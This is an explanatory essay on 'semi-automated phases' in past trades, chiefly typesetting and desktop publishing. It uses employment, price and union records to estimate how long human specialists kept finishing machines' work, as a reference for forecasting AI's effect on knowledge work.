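# Semi-automated phases in past creative trades, and what they say about AI and knowledge work

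## What is a semi-automated phase, and how can its beginning and end be dated?

A semi-automated phase is the period in which a tool does a large part of a job and cuts its price, but a person must still finish the product. This may mean operating the machine, correcting its output, choosing among its results, or taking responsibility for errors. Typesetting, desktop publishing, architectural rendering and stock illustration have gone through this phase or are still in it. Forecasters care about these phases because their typical length, if they have one, could serve as a starting estimate for how long people will go on finishing AI's work. The past cases used to make that estimate are its reference class, and the estimate can be no more accurate than their dates.

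Two economists place the start of bank tellers' semi-automated phase more than a decade apart. Cash machines took over much of the routine handling of notes, so each branch needed fewer tellers. Branches also became cheaper to run, and banks opened more of them. Adam Schickling (2026), in *Vanguard Chief Economist*, dates the spread of cash machines to the 1980s, while James Bessen (2015), in *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations*, dates their wide deployment to the late 1990s and early 2000s. Schickling describes American teller employment as broadly stable from 1980 to 2010. It declined afterwards, when customers began to bank by phone. The share of customers using branches as their main channel fell from 36% in 2007 to 9% in 2025.

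Some tools help a worker without starting a semi-automated phase. In *Types of Labor-Saving Changes*, Harry Jerome (1934) gives the example of the mechanical stoker on a steam locomotive. A locomotive fitted with one still carries an engineer and a fireman, though the fireman may shovel less. The barcode scanner is a borderline case. According to Bessen, it cut cashiers' checkout times by 18 to 19%, which is a real saving but not a large part of the job.

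The American glass-bottle industry moved towards full replacement in steps. George Barnett's *Chapters on Machinery and Labor* (1926) records that three skilled blowers working by hand made 3,600 quart fruit jars a day. Two men at a semi-automatic machine, which came into general use from 1898, made 4,300, and output still depended on their skill. The Owens automatic machine, from 1905, needed only supervision, and the supervisor's speed did not affect output. Partial and full automation can have opposite effects on jobs. In the model in Growiec's *Automation, Partial and Full* (2021), automating some steps of a complex task raises demand for human work in the remaining steps, while automating all of them lowers it.

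### Three things to date

A historian of a trade can date changes in the price of the product, the number of specialists employed, and the share of the task that people still do. These three measures seldom move together. Bessen notes that machines took over 98% of the labour of weaving cloth during the nineteenth century, but the number of weavers grew.

Telephone switching, the work of connecting one caller's line to another's, shows the same thing over a shorter period. Machines replaced operators in over half of the American telephone network between 1920 and 1940, according to Feigenbaum and Gross's *Answering the Call of Automation*. The U.S. Census Bureau counted about 249,000 telephone operators in 1930, modestly fewer in 1940 (214,000), and 375,000 in 1950.

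Prices can also lag. Later versions of the Owens machine produced as much per worker as eighteen hand blowers, yet Barnett estimates that the price of its bottles fell only about 15% between 1905 and 1914. The Owens company sold rights to selected manufacturers and preferred a good margin to a price war.

### Dating the start

A workable rule is that a semi-automated phase starts once the tool is in commercial use and either the price of the product or the labour per unit has clearly fallen. A fall in either is enough because, in cases like the Owens machine, labour per unit fell long before customers saw much benefit.

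The date of invention is a poor guide to when a phase began. Automatic telephone switching dates from March 1889, but AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, installed its first dial telephones only in November 1919 (Feigenbaum and Gross 2021, *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*). The inventor, Almon Strowger, had offered the system to AT&T's Bell companies but, according to the Richmond Fed, never got a reply. For years those companies used automatic exchanges only as a stopgap, in markets too small to justify an operator. A phase dated from the patent would include thirty years in which most of Bell's customers did not use automatic switching.

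"Labour per unit" also depends on which labour is counted. Jerome gives the example of a hypothetical brickworks that replaces its moulding machines. The number of machine operators falls from 70 to 50 for the same output, so output per operator rises by 40%. Across the plant's whole workforce of 2,000, the gain is only 1.3%, and it disappears once Jerome adds the labour of building the new machines and carrying bricks to more distant markets. The narrow measure is the right one for dating a phase in a particular trade, because the question is what happened to the moulders, but it makes the change look much bigger than it was for the brick industry.

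### Dating the end

Two reasonable rules for dating the end of a semi-automated phase can give dates decades apart. Under the employment rule, a phase ends when the number of specialists has fallen about 90% from its peak. Under the removal rule, it ends when output no longer suffers if the specialist leaves.

The removal rule follows milestones that Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI forecasting, proposes in Planned Obsolescence. Cotra asks how much output a sector would lose if all the people in it stopped work. Machines reach "adequacy" when they can produce anything unaided, and "parity" when losing the machines would reduce output more than losing the people. They reach "supremacy" when output would rise without the people. Chess has already reached supremacy, because a human partner adds nothing to a strong program and costs money. Under the removal rule, a semi-automated phase ends just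 before supremacy, when removing the people would no longer reduce output. Cotra also warns that, for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast.

Telephone operators show how much the end date depends on the rule chosen. AT&T replaced its last manual exchange, on Santa Catalina Island in California, in June 1978. After that, no local call on its network needed an operator to connect it, which satisfies the removal rule for local calls. Conversable Economist's *Telephone switchboard operators rise and fall* (2020) gives 342,000 operators at telephone companies in 1950 and 40,000 in the telecommunications industry in 1984. That is a drop of 88%, so the trade had almost reached the employment rule's threshold by 1984.

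| Start of the phase | End by the removal rule (1978) | End by the employment rule (after 1984) |
|---|---|---|
| Invention of automatic switching, 1889 | 89 years | more than 95 years |
| First AT&T dial telephones, 1919 | 59 years | more than 65 years |

Only the lower row follows the start rule, and even there the answer varies by at least six years. A different count of operators shifts it further. The Census Bureau's tables, which cover operators in every industry, show about 420,000 in 1970, more than in 1950. By that count, the decline had not begun by 1970, eight years before AT&T finished automating.

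The employment rule needs only published counts, but it gives a late date, and a trade can lose 90% of its people for reasons unrelated to the machine, such as a change in taste or cheaper labour abroad. The removal rule comes closer to what a forecaster wants to know. However, nobody removes all of a trade's specialists to test it, so the date has to come from the first firms that manage without them. It also requires a decision about which output counts, because callers were still asking operators for collect calls around 1980. Where records allow, it is better to give both dates, because the gap between them shows how long a trade kept employing people after it could have managed without them.

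### The last remaining worker

Forecasting questions often ask when a job will be "fully automated", a test that sounds stricter than either rule but is much less useful in practice. *Full automation is a slippery metric*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains why with an imaginary film worker named Hilda. Suppose software makes almost the whole film, but Hilda, the last person in the process, is good at making small changes to the script. If she costs little, the studio has no reason to let her go, and film-making won't be fully automated for as long as she wants the job. Similarly, a company might keep a human chief executive with hardly any duties because the law requires someone to hold the office.

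The date when the semi-automated phase ended for elevators depends on the rule used. The Health Care Blog, citing the elevator engineer Stephen Nichols, dates push buttons to 1892, automatic doors to 1948 and the first elevator without an operator to 1950, in an office building in Dallas. The census counted about 97,000 elevator operators in 1950, 77,000 in 1960 and 37,000 in 1970. Under the removal rule, the phase ended in about 1950, when an elevator first ran without an operator, at least for new buildings with the latest equipment. Under the employment rule, it ended some time after 1970, because the number of operators had fallen by only 62% by then. Full automation would have no date on this evidence, since The New York Sun's *Today's Elevator Operators May Do More Than Just Push Buttons* found operators still working in a few dozen of New York's most exclusive apartment houses, decades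 after elevators could run without them.

### How a phase ends

A semi-automated phase may end when a machine takes over the finishing work, as the Owens machine did with much of bottle-making. It may also end when the specialist's tasks pass to another occupation, or to customers who now have the tool. Bank customers, for example, took over much of the teller's work by using their phones. Or the occupation may disappear because its product goes out of use. Bessen cites carriage makers, who lost their jobs because people bought cars, not because carriage-making was automated.

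Replacement by a machine and absorption by the customer can be hard to tell apart. Elevator passengers press the button and telephone subscribers dial the number, so some of what looks like replacement is customers taking over part of the work. The difference still matters for forecasting, because absorption can begin while the machine is well short of the specialist's standard, if customers find the result good enough.

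Machines rarely eliminate an occupation completely. Bessen followed the 271 detailed occupations in the 1950 census to 2010 and attributed only one disappearance, that of the elevator operator, largely to automation, according to Time's *What history says about the risk of AI automating jobs away*. Fox News' *Machines have only completely stolen one US occupation since 1950* adds that 32 other occupations ended through loss of demand and five through technological obsolescence. These figures are only partly reassuring, because they don't count occupations that have nearly vanished as eliminated by automation. Telephone operators, for example, are still a category in American statistics, with fewer than 2,000 people. Dating the end of a phase by when the last worker leaves therefore has the same problem with Hilda as the forecasting questions do.

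### Displacement, elasticity and unfinished cases

Barnett separated two quantities that are often confused in arguments about machinery. Potential displacement is the number of workers who would be needed to make the machine's output by the old method. Actual displacement is the number who lost their place in the trade. In 1905 American factories had 250 semi-automatic bottle machines, each doing the work of about six hand blowers over two shifts. The potential displacement was therefore about 1,500, a quarter of the roughly 6,000 blowers in the trade in 1897. But the number of hand blowers had risen to 9,000 by 1905, and Barnett found almost no displacement from the trade as a whole. Some individuals still did badly. Many men who had specialised in wide-mouth jars could not make other bottles or would not move to where the work was, and newcomers took those jobs.

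Jerome put the distinction into a formula for the labour-saving ratio:

S = 1 − N / (O × P)

S is the share of labour that the new method saves, N is the number of workers under the new method, O is the number under the old one, and P is the new output divided by the old. If a crew shrinks from 20 to 10 while output doubles, S is 1 − 10 / (20 × 2), or three quarters. The old method would have needed 40 people for the new output, which is the potential displacement in Barnett's sense, while the crew actually lost ten people.

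Whether the two numbers are close depends largely on how much more people buy when the price falls. The price elasticity of demand is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by 1%. The English economist Hobson observed in 1893 that halving a price might treble or quadruple sales of one kind of good but raise sales of another by only 20%. If the labour needed for each unit also halves, trebled sales require 50% more workers, while a 20% rise in sales requires 40% fewer.

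A demand elasticity of one is usually too low to save the jobs because, as Barnett pointed out, prices fall by a smaller percentage than labour costs do. The buyer still pays for materials, and now for the machine as well. Suppose that labour makes up half the price of a product and a machine halves the labour needed to make it. The price can then fall by a quarter at most, but sales must double to keep everyone at work, which takes an elasticity of about four. Demand for glass bottles was far less elastic. A bottle is a small part of the price of what is in it, so cheaper bottles raised sales only slightly. The blowers' good years came mainly from a growing taste for goods packed in glass.

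The remaining difficulty is that some phases have not ended yet, so we know only their minimum length. Statisticians call such cases censored. Suppose the phase lasted 20 years in one trade and 30 in another, and has run for 60 years so far in a third. Leaving out the third trade gives an average of 25 years. Counting it as though it ended today gives about 37, which is still too low. Long phases are the most likely to be unfinished when someone compiles the list, so a forecaster who uses only completed phases will tend to underestimate how long the next phase will last.

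## How long did machines need human operators in typesetting?

Typesetting is arranging letters into lines and pages for printing, and the specialists who did it were called compositors. Typesetting machines needed trained operators for about eighty years, from the early 1890s, when American newspapers began buying the Linotype in quantity, to the mid-1970s. The operator's job ended when reporters started typing their stories into a computer, because nobody had to retype them.

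### From the type case to the newsroom terminal

A compositor working by hand picked metal letters one at a time from a case divided into compartments and lined them up in a small tray called a composing stick. According to William Pretzer's *The Quest for Autonomy and Discipline*, this method did not change substantially between Gutenberg's day and the end of the nineteenth century. The difficult part was ending the line. Every line had to fill the same width tightly, or the type would work loose on the press, so the compositor had to judge whether another word would fit. If it did not, the compositor either replaced the spaces between the words with wider or narrower ones or hyphenated a word. After printing, every letter had to be put back into its compartment, a chore that John Seybold (1984), in *The World of Digital Typesetting*, calls a large part of the business.

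The Linotype, first installed at the New York Tribune in 1886, ended the work of spacing lines and putting type back by hand. When the operator pressed a key, the machine released a small brass mould of that letter, and the moulds slid into a row with expanding wedges between the words. When the row was nearly full, the operator sent it to be cast. The wedges spread the words to fill the width, and the machine cast the whole line from molten metal as a solid bar of type, then returned the moulds to their places. The operator still read the manuscript, typed it and chose where each line ended. A proofreader still had to find the mistakes, and correcting one wrong letter could mean resetting the rest of the paragraph.

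Punched tape separated typing from casting. Walter Morey, a former composing-room superintendent, developed the system by the early 1930s, but few newspapers used it before the 1950s. A typist at a separate keyboard punched a code of holes into a paper tape, which worked the keys of a Linotype. A pointer on the keyboard showed the total width of the letters, so the typist could tell when a line was full. One person could mind two to four casting machines at once. The typist needed ordinary typing skills and some extra training, but not an apprenticeship of four to six years. In 1951 the two main American news agencies began to send out stories with the line endings already in the code, so local newspapers could print them without typing them.

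Phototypesetting replaced the metal type with images of letters exposed on film or photographic paper, which suited offset printing because its plates were made photographically. An early model, the Intertype Fotosetter, went on public show in 1950. It kept the keyboard and circulating moulds of the older machines, so the operator's job changed little. Computers changed the work more. From the early 1960s they could calculate line endings and insert hyphens, so the typist could just type the text.

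The screen terminal came last. In June 1970 the Harris Corporation showed a terminal that let an editor move a marker through a story and insert or delete words. Harris had designed it for editors shortening news-agency stories, but many newspapers first saw it as a better way to correct tape. By the late 1970s, most terminals in publishing connected reporters and editors to a central computer. At the New York Times, as Carla Marie Rupp described it, a reporter pressed a few keys to send the finished article from the screen to the paper's computer memory. Seybold points out that this way of working made writers responsible for the accuracy of the text, including spelling.

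| Method | Typing or picking out the text | Ending the lines | Forming the letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | Compositor | Compositor | Ready-made metal type |
| Linotype | Linotype operator | Linotype operator | Linotype |
| Punched tape | Tape typist | Tape typist, with a width counter | Linotype, running from the tape |
| Computer and phototypesetter | Typist | Computer | Phototypesetter |
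| Newsroom terminal | Reporter | Computer | Phototypesetter |

Typing was the last of these tasks to leave the composing room. Reporters had long written their stories on typewriters, and printers had then retyped them. When reporters began writing on terminals, printers no longer had to retype their stories.

### The Linotype and the hand compositors

The best evidence on the first decades comes from Barnett's 1904 study of the Linotype, which he reprinted in 1926 with his work on bottle machines. The Linotype spread slowly at first. Its manufacturer made only 304 in the five years to 1891, then 288 in 1892 alone and 1,076 in 1895. By January 1904, about 7,500 were in use in the United States and Canada.

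Barnett used these figures to estimate how many hand compositors the machines could have displaced. Printers measured output in ems, an em being a square of the type size, or about two average letters. A hand compositor set no more than 1,000 ems an hour on average and a Linotype operator at least 4,000, so 7,500 machines did the work of 30,000 hand compositors. Many machines ran for two or three shifts, with about three operators for every two machines, which raises the figure to 45,000. Operators worked about eight hours a day, while hand compositors had worked ten, so the estimate falls by a fifth to 36,000.

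Seybold puts the machine's advantage at three to one instead of four to one, with 6,000 letters an hour against 2,000. The two estimates probably describe different years. Six thousand letters is about 3,000 ems, the speed a union committee from Indianapolis found when it inspected the machines in New York in 1891. Operators needed several years of practice to reach 4,000 or 5,000 ems an hour.

On Barnett's assumptions, about 11,000 people would have been running the 7,500 machines. If the amount of printing had stayed the same, the trade would so have had about 25,000 fewer jobs. That would have been a heavy loss, since the census figures Barnett cites imply that the United States had only about 106,000 printers and compositors in 1900.

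According to a union report on 15 New York offices in 1895, the offices employed 1,512 printers before they installed 293 Linotypes and 968 afterwards, a fall of 36%. At the speed operators had reached by then, the machines did the work of about 1,000 hand compositors on a single shift, but the offices employed only 544 fewer printers. Barnett attributes the difference mainly to the 300 to 400 printers who had moved from setting type by hand to operating the machines.

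Compositors fared worst from 1894 to 1896. The International Typographical Union (ITU), to which a large share of them belonged, paid no unemployment benefit and relied on sharing out the work. In several cities it limited members to five days a week so that others could fill in. Older printers who had set only plain columns of text suffered most. Larger offices had been dividing the trade into such specialties since the early nineteenth century, as Pretzer describes, and the Linotype was best at setting plain text. These men could not work the machine fast enough and lacked the training for other printing jobs. Some moved to small towns without Linotypes, while others left the trade.

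Barnett judged that, from 1897, growing demand more than made up for the Linotype's effect on employment. Printers and publishers generally believed that newspapers that had bought Linotypes around 1895 employed as many printers by 1900 as they had before buying the machines.

Much of the new demand came from within the newspapers. Many had saved money by filling columns with "plate matter", which was ready-made and unpopular, instead of setting their own type. Most of those that bought machines stopped using it. Editors became more willing to discard text that an operator had already set. Publishers also added capacity for the last hours before press time, when they needed the most people. Later they competed by printing bigger papers, while book and commercial printers competed by cutting prices. In 1896 the American Bookmaker, a trade journal, complained that fewer than one in ten firms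 with typesetting machines were making more profit than before.

Machines cut the labour cost of setting type by about 70%, judging by union rates. In the ten biggest American cities, the union rate for setting type by hand averaged 39.6 cents per 1,000 ems for day work in 1891. The union minimum for machine operators averaged 51 cents an hour in 1904, which comes to between 10 and 13 cents per 1,000 ems at 4,000 to 5,000 ems an hour. The full cost of typesetting, including the machine, fell by less.

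It is hard to tell how much of the recovery was due to cheaper typesetting, because the worst years for displaced printers were also years of business depression, and the growth after 1897 coincided with a general revival. But Barnett's study of stonecutters suggests that workers could fare very badly when machines entered a trade and demand did not grow. The price of limestone set in Chicago fell by about 40% between the late 1880s and 1913, as planing machines came into use. Builders were turning to concrete and terra cotta, however, and bought no more stone than before. By 1915 about half of America's stonecutters had probably lost their places in the trade.

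### Why printers got the keyboard

Growing demand kept up the amount of work, but publishers might have given it to cheaper workers, which the ITU set out to prevent. In 1888, when fewer than 100 machines were running, it supported recognising them. The next year it required union offices to put only trained printers on the machines. Until 1903 it also kept apprentices off them almost completely, so that displaced printers would have the first chance to learn. Local unions agreed to lower wages for learners, and several of the larger ones bought or rented machines for their members to practise on.

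The union's leaders advised against competing with the Linotype on price. In 1894 the union's president, Prescott, told the annual convention that hand compositors would have to accept pay cuts of 40 to 60% to compete, and that almost any unskilled job would then give them a better living. Some displaced men still tried to compete, forming partnerships that sold ready-set type to publishers below the union rate. The union concentrated on shortening the working day. By 1904 operators in the biggest cities earned slightly more for eight hours than hand compositors had earned for ten.

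Samuel Gompers, president of the American Federation of Labor, thought that the union's strength had saved the printers from disaster. One of the federation's organisers, D. F. Kennedy, told a government commission that typists would otherwise have been running the machines. Barnett disagreed. Employers in several cities had tried unskilled operators and given up. Non-union offices, which were free to hire anyone, nearly always chose printers, as did employers in the other countries that used the Linotype. Employers did not turn to women either, even though women generally earned less. Women held about 15% of printing and compositing jobs in 1900 but about 5% of machine operators' jobs in 1904.

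Barnett also reasoned that a union rule with no economic basis would have weakened over time. But union members made up 92% of male operators in 1901 and about 94% in 1904. The union collected these figures itself and missed some non-union operators, so they are weaker evidence than the hiring decisions of non-union offices. Those decisions are hard to explain unless a printer was worth the higher wage.

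Printers became Linotype operators because the machine's output depended directly on the operator's skill, whereas the attendants of many other machines merely kept them running. A Linotype operator needed to know everything a hand compositor knew, except where the letters lay in the case, and had to apply it faster. The union gave printers the chance to prove this before employers settled on someone else.

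### Tape and the New York strike

The Linotype was still the normal way of setting type seventy years later. Manufacturers had sold more than 100,000 machines of this kind by about 1970, and Seybold estimates that over 35,000 were still available for use in American composing rooms in the late 1960s. The ITU had 113,000 members in about 1962, according to Vanity Fair's *The Long Goodbye* (2012). That is enough to show that machines had not eliminated the trade's workforce, although union membership is not a census count.

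Punched tape weakened the case for employing skilled operators. Seybold reports that shops using it generally got more typing done per hour worked, even counting the people who minded the casting machines. Computers then took over deciding where lines ended, which had required a printer's judgement. The Los Angeles Times, which had no unions, was among the newspapers that rushed to install typesetting computers. During the 1960s, many other American papers adopted "cold type", the trade's name for typesetting without molten metal.

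New York's newspapers automated more slowly. Joshua Freeman's *Working-Class New York* (2000) describes composing rooms where even the foremen belonged to the ITU's Local 6 and the union had a virtual veto over automation. Its members also had the right to reset type, such as advertisements, that an outside shop had already set. This duplicate work cost the publishers $1.2 million a year, according to *Vanity Fair*.

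In December 1962 New York's newspaper printers went on strike over pay, hours and the publishers' wish to set financial tables from news-agency tape. The city went 114 days without most of its newspapers. Under the settlement, the publishers could use tape within strict limits, but they could not lay anyone off because of it and had to share the savings with the union.

Having to share the savings with a union could make a new machine unattractive to a publisher. Time's *Newsmen v. Printers* reported that when Dorothy Schiff, the publisher of the New York Post, tried to install a typesetting computer, the union demanded half of the wage savings, and she gave up the computer.

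The Newspaper Guild, the union of reporters and other white-collar staff, went on strike at the New York Times in 1965 to get a veto like the printers', but failed. Time reported that the Guild settled for a promise that it would keep jurisdiction over jobs connected with new machines. Within about ten years, those machines included terminals on reporters' desks.

### The 1974 agreement

The printers lost their veto in the spring of 1974, when managers at the Daily News brought out the paper without them during a dispute. The newspaper still needed people to set its type, but they no longer had to be printers. Helen Zalph, a printer there, recalled in a 1981 interview (History Matters, *They Have Largely Destroyed The Pride Of Craft*) that members of other unions crossed the picket line and did some of the printers' work.

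In July the union reached an eleven-year agreement with the Times and the News. Its members approved the contract by 1,009 votes to 41, according to Time's *New York Goes Modern*. The contract guaranteed lifetime jobs to the regular printers and full-time substitutes. History of Information's *"The New York Times" and "NY Daily News" Introduce Typesetting Automation* puts their number at 1,785, including 810 at the Times. In return, the publishers could automate without limit, ignore seniority when they reassigned or retrained printers, abolish old work rules and leave vacated jobs unfilled. According to Freeman, the publishers already had more printers than they needed, so they offered $2,500 to anyone who agreed to retire and gave every printer six months' paid leave.

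Even though it was free to convert as it chose, the Times took four years to complete the change. It had 160 Linotypes at the start and last used them for the issue of 2 July 1978.

Zalph said in 1981 that the Daily News had half the printers it had when the new system began, and that they did almost double the work or more, although the equipment did not yet run properly. Each printer was therefore producing nearly four times as much, about the gain Barnett had found for the Linotype over setting by hand. The growth of printing eventually made up for a gain of that size in the 1890s but not in the 1970s, at least in New York, where the seven daily newspapers of 1962 had become three by 1967. Zalph thought the printers could have produced much more "if there were call for it".

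Reporters were also taking over some of the printers' remaining work. They could send their stories to the computer, but only printers were supposed to proofread or correct them on the screen. Zalph said the printers had no way of knowing whether reporters followed this rule. In the hot-metal days, printers had chased anyone else off the floor for touching the type.

The agreement protected people who already had jobs but left the union few ways to bring in younger members. In 1986 the ITU merged into the much larger Communications Workers of America (CWA). In *As the Ink Fades*, Michael Neuschatz, who set type in the early 1970s, and the design scholar Dakota Brown partly blame the union for its own decline, discussing its reluctance to adapt as quickly as employers did.

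The job guarantees outlasted the union. One printer covered by the 1974 agreement was still on the Times payroll in 2012. In Detroit, newspaper workers ended a long strike in 1997. The CWA reported that about 90 people there still had lifetime guarantees when a later contract offered them $70,000 each to retire early.

### How far did union contracts lengthen the phase?

Union contracts added decades to the time New York newspapers employed printers, but probably much less to the time they needed printers to do the work. By 1979, people commonly blamed the union for the delay. *Laser Scanning and Facsimile at the New York Times* (1979) reports that people had once portrayed the Times as stifled by old technology and union work rules.

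The delay at the Times was at most about fifteen years, since papers without unions were installing typesetting computers in the early 1960s and the Times stopped using hot metal in 1978. However, the early computers still needed people to type the text, and corrections were awkward because a typist often had to identify each faulty line by its number and type the correction separately. The machines that cast metal lines produced most American type until about 1970, which suggests that many employers outside New York also had reasons to keep them.

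The technology came much closer to replacing printers once editors could correct text on a screen, which became practical in 1970. New York's agreement with the union followed in 1974, and the Times converted in 1978. The union can hardly be blamed for the delay after 1974, since it had already agreed to let the publishers automate as they wished.

When Chicago's printers went on strike in 1947, before the new equipment was ready, the newspapers kept publishing for nearly two years by having clerical staff type the columns on typewriters that could produce even margins. The pages looked uneven, and the papers did not find a satisfactory replacement for the Linotype and its operator.

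Some work existed only because of the contracts. Printers reset advertisements that had arrived ready to print, and a hot-metal printer was still on the Times payroll 34 years after the last Linotype stopped. But the job guarantees covered a fixed group of people, so they lengthened individual careers without keeping the trade open to newcomers.

Under the removal rule, the semi-automated phase in New York newspapers ended in 1974, when the Daily News came out without its printers. It had lasted 82 years, counting from 1892, when Linotype sales took off. Even if union contracts caused all fifteen years of delay, the phase would have lasted nearly seventy years without them. Under the employment rule it ended later, because half of the Daily News printers still worked there in 1981. Typesetting firms that worked for outside customers also survived into the 1980s, until page-layout software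 on personal computers let those customers do the work themselves.

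## What became of the desktop publisher, a job the new tools created?

Desktop publishing means composing finished pages of type and pictures on a personal computer. From 1985 it took away much of the work of typesetting firms that served outside customers. It also created a new specialist, the desktop publisher, who ran the layout software for other people. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Desktop Publishers*, 4,600 Americans held that job in 2025, down from about 32,000 in 2006. Layout still needed a person, but graphic designers, web designers and editors learned the software and did the layout along with their other work.

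### How one person came to make the whole page

Newspaper terminals had already let reporters take over the printers' typing, but the terminals needed a central computer and a phototypesetter. A small company that wanted a brochure still sent its text to a typesetting shop. The shop returned columns of type on photographic paper, someone pasted them onto a board beside the pictures, and the printer photographed the board to make a plate.

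By July 1985 a customer could buy four products that together replaced most of these steps:

- The Apple Macintosh, a personal computer costing about $2,500, showed a page on the screen much as it would look in print.
- PageMaker, a layout program from the Aldus Corporation, let the user arrange text and pictures on that page.
- PostScript, a page-description language from Adobe, turned the layout into instructions stating which letter or line went where, and at what size.
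- The Apple LaserWriter, a laser printer costing about $7,000, carried out those instructions at 300 dots per inch.

The printer cost so much more than the Macintosh that smoliva, in *Computer Chronicles Revisited, Part 45*, calls the computer effectively an accessory. Paul Brainerd, the founder of Aldus, had worked for a Minneapolis newspaper and then for Atex, which made text-editing systems for newspapers and magazines. In the Computer History Museum's *Brainerd, Paul oral history*, he compares the new industry to a stool whose three legs were PageMaker, PostScript and the Macintosh.

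PostScript's instructions did not depend on any one printer, so the same file could produce a rough proof on the LaserWriter and then a sharp page on a Linotronic imagesetter. The imagesetter used a laser to expose type on film or photographic paper at 1,200 dots per inch or more. A designer could therefore finish a page in the office and pay someone else only for the final output.

Brainerd aimed his sales pitch at the typesetting shops' customers. BYTE's *Desktop Publishing with the Mac* (1985) reported his view that small companies could now produce multipage documents without pasting up boards or paying for outside typesetting.

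The first results of desktop publishing were worse than a typesetter's work. Frank Romano recalls in the printing-trade publication WhatTheyThink (2011) that designers who used to cover typesetters' proofs with changes suddenly lowered their standards once they set the type themselves. Customers were already doing the work by the time later layout programs, such as QuarkXPress and Adobe InDesign, handled more of the fine points automatically.

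### Typesetting shops and service bureaus

Romano estimates that, at their peak, about 4,000 companies in North America set type for printers, publishers and advertising agencies. The Census Bureau counted 3,364 such establishments in the United States in 1987. Employment at these establishments dipped from 34,500 in 1985, the year PageMaker appeared, to 33,600 in 1986, but rose to 38,200 by 1988. Over the next four years it fell by almost a third.

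Typesetting shops were one branch of the prepress trade, the firms that prepared pages for printers. The other large branch made printing plates and the film that printers used to make their own.

| Year | Employees in trade typesetting | Employees in platemaking services | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 37,600 | 31,800 | 69,400 |
| 1992 | 26,100 | 38,700 | 64,800 |
| 1997 | 27,800 | 24,900 | 52,700 |

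These are census figures, and the last row comes from the Census Bureau's *1997 Economic Census*. By about 2007, only 25,000 people worked in prepress trade shops, according to the industry analyst Joe Webb in WhatTheyThink. Most of them managed publishing systems and barely knew what typography or platemaking had been.

Romano writes that only a few typesetting services were left by 1995, which seems to conflict with the 2,069 establishments in the 1997 census. Most likely, typesetting was no longer the main source of income for many of the survivors. Romano mentions other work such as proofreading and XML encoding (marking up text so that computers can process it). The census figures fit this explanation, since receipts rose from $1.6 billion to $2.3 billion between 1992 and 1997 while the number of shops fell by 18%.

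Film output kept the platemaking branch growing for a while. At the launch of desktop publishing in 1985, Romano sat near the owners of a San Francisco-area chain of copy shops, who imagined designers along Market Street making pages, proofing them on a laser printer and sending in the disks for high-resolution output. Firms that sold this output became known as service bureaus, and some were former typesetters. Eye (1991), a design magazine, described the acrimony when designers forced typesetters to become "bromide bureaux", named after the photographic paper they supplied. Many typesetters went out of business instead, and their expertise was lost.

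The service bureau's remaining step disappeared when printers could make plates directly from a customer's file, without film. Suppliers had tried this in the 1970s, but it didn't begin to displace film until the 1990s. In 1997 Design Week's *Separate and conquer* described it as a new threat to the British firms that supplied film. *Indy prepress shops in danger of extinction*, in the Australian trade magazine Print21, later explained that printers that bought their own platemaking machines stopped buying film, and could often get the files they needed from the advertising agency or the customer's art department. Romano dates the end of laser imagesetting to 2008, which would mean the service bureaus lasted a little over twenty years.

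Employment also fell among prepress workers inside printing companies. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Prepress Technicians and Workers* counted 71,000 prepress technicians in 2006, plus 48,000 job printers, who both prepared and printed pages. The bureau's May 2018 estimate, which leaves out the self-employed, was about 30,000 technicians. A separate survey of households, in FRED's *Employed full time* (2026), shows full-time prepress workers falling from 57,000 in 2000 to 6,000 in 2025. Its yearly figures are erratic (14,000 in 2018, 27,000 in 2019 and 12,000 in 2020), so they are more reliable for the direction of the change than for its size. Valley News reported that printing support eventually became so small that government statisticians stopped listing it separately in the database behind their monthly jobs report.

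### The specialist in between

Using desktop publishing software well was harder than buying it, so many organisations hired someone to run it. In 2006, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Desktop Publishers*, people in this job chose typefaces and column widths, scanned and adjusted photographs, combined them with the text and sent the finished file to a printer. Some also wrote headlines or edited copy. Their other job titles included typographer, compositor and layout artist, so the category covered some people whose work had an older name.

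Desktop publishing was semi-automated from the start. The software spaced and positioned the type, while the desktop publisher did the finishing work of choosing, adjusting, correcting and delivering the page. Other people could also learn the job. In 2006 employers still preferred experienced desktop publishers because the work took a long time to learn well. Twenty years later, the bureau described the standard preparation as an associate's degree and about one month of on-the-job training, compared with up to six years for a compositor's apprenticeship.

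Even in 2006, the bureau saw people in other occupations learning desktop publishing skills as part of their regular work. Newspaper writers and editors were laying out more of their own pages, and companies were producing newsletters and reports in-house. The bureau now expects employers to hire fewer desktop publishers because graphic designers, web designers and editors increasingly do the layout, and because organisations publish more material electronically.

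The desktop publisher's job is the clearest case of absorption. Elevator passengers could replace the operator because the machine did nearly everything except press the button. A designer who lays out a page does all the work that the software left to the desktop publisher, using the same software. The employer mainly saves the handover, in which someone who has already decided how a page should look explains it to a specialist, waits for a proof and sends back corrections. Once the designer can use the program, explaining the page may take as long as laying it out.

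The median pay of those still working as desktop publishers was $55,290 in 2025, above the $50,980 for all American workers. About a third worked in publishing and broadcasting, a fifth were self-employed, and another 11% worked for religious, civic, professional and similar organisations. Some employers evidently still pay for a specialist, though far fewer than before.

How long the phase lasted depends heavily on the rule used to define its end. The number of desktop publishers fell by 86% between 2006 and 2025. If 2006 was the peak, employment has not yet fallen by the 90% that the employment rule requires, forty years after PageMaker. The bureau's projection of 4,000 jobs in 2035 would still leave the fall just short of 90%. Under the removal rule, the phase was over in some studios almost as soon as it began. By the late 1980s individual designers fully controlled work they used to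 contract out, according to Dakota Brown's *American Graphic Design in the 1990s* (2019). Organisations without such designers still needed desktop publishers, but that need gradually declined as their other staff learned the software.

### Who got the new design jobs?

Graphic design grew while typesetting shops shrank. Webb counts about 52,000 employees in American graphic design firms in 1987, plus about 4,000 freelancers. Roughly twenty years later there were 73,000 employees and 90,000 freelancers, nearly three times as many people in all. Freelancers made up four fifths of the increase, which is consistent with a technology that let one person produce a finished page without a shop.

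More recent counts are higher still but measure something different. O*NET OnLine's *Wisconsin Employment Trends* gives 265,900 graphic designers in the United States in 2024, wherever they worked, whereas Webb's figures leave out designers employed by, say, a bank or a publisher. The official projection for 2034 is 271,500, so the long growth may be nearly over. Firsthand's *Digital Designers* counts web and digital interface designers separately, at about 128,600.

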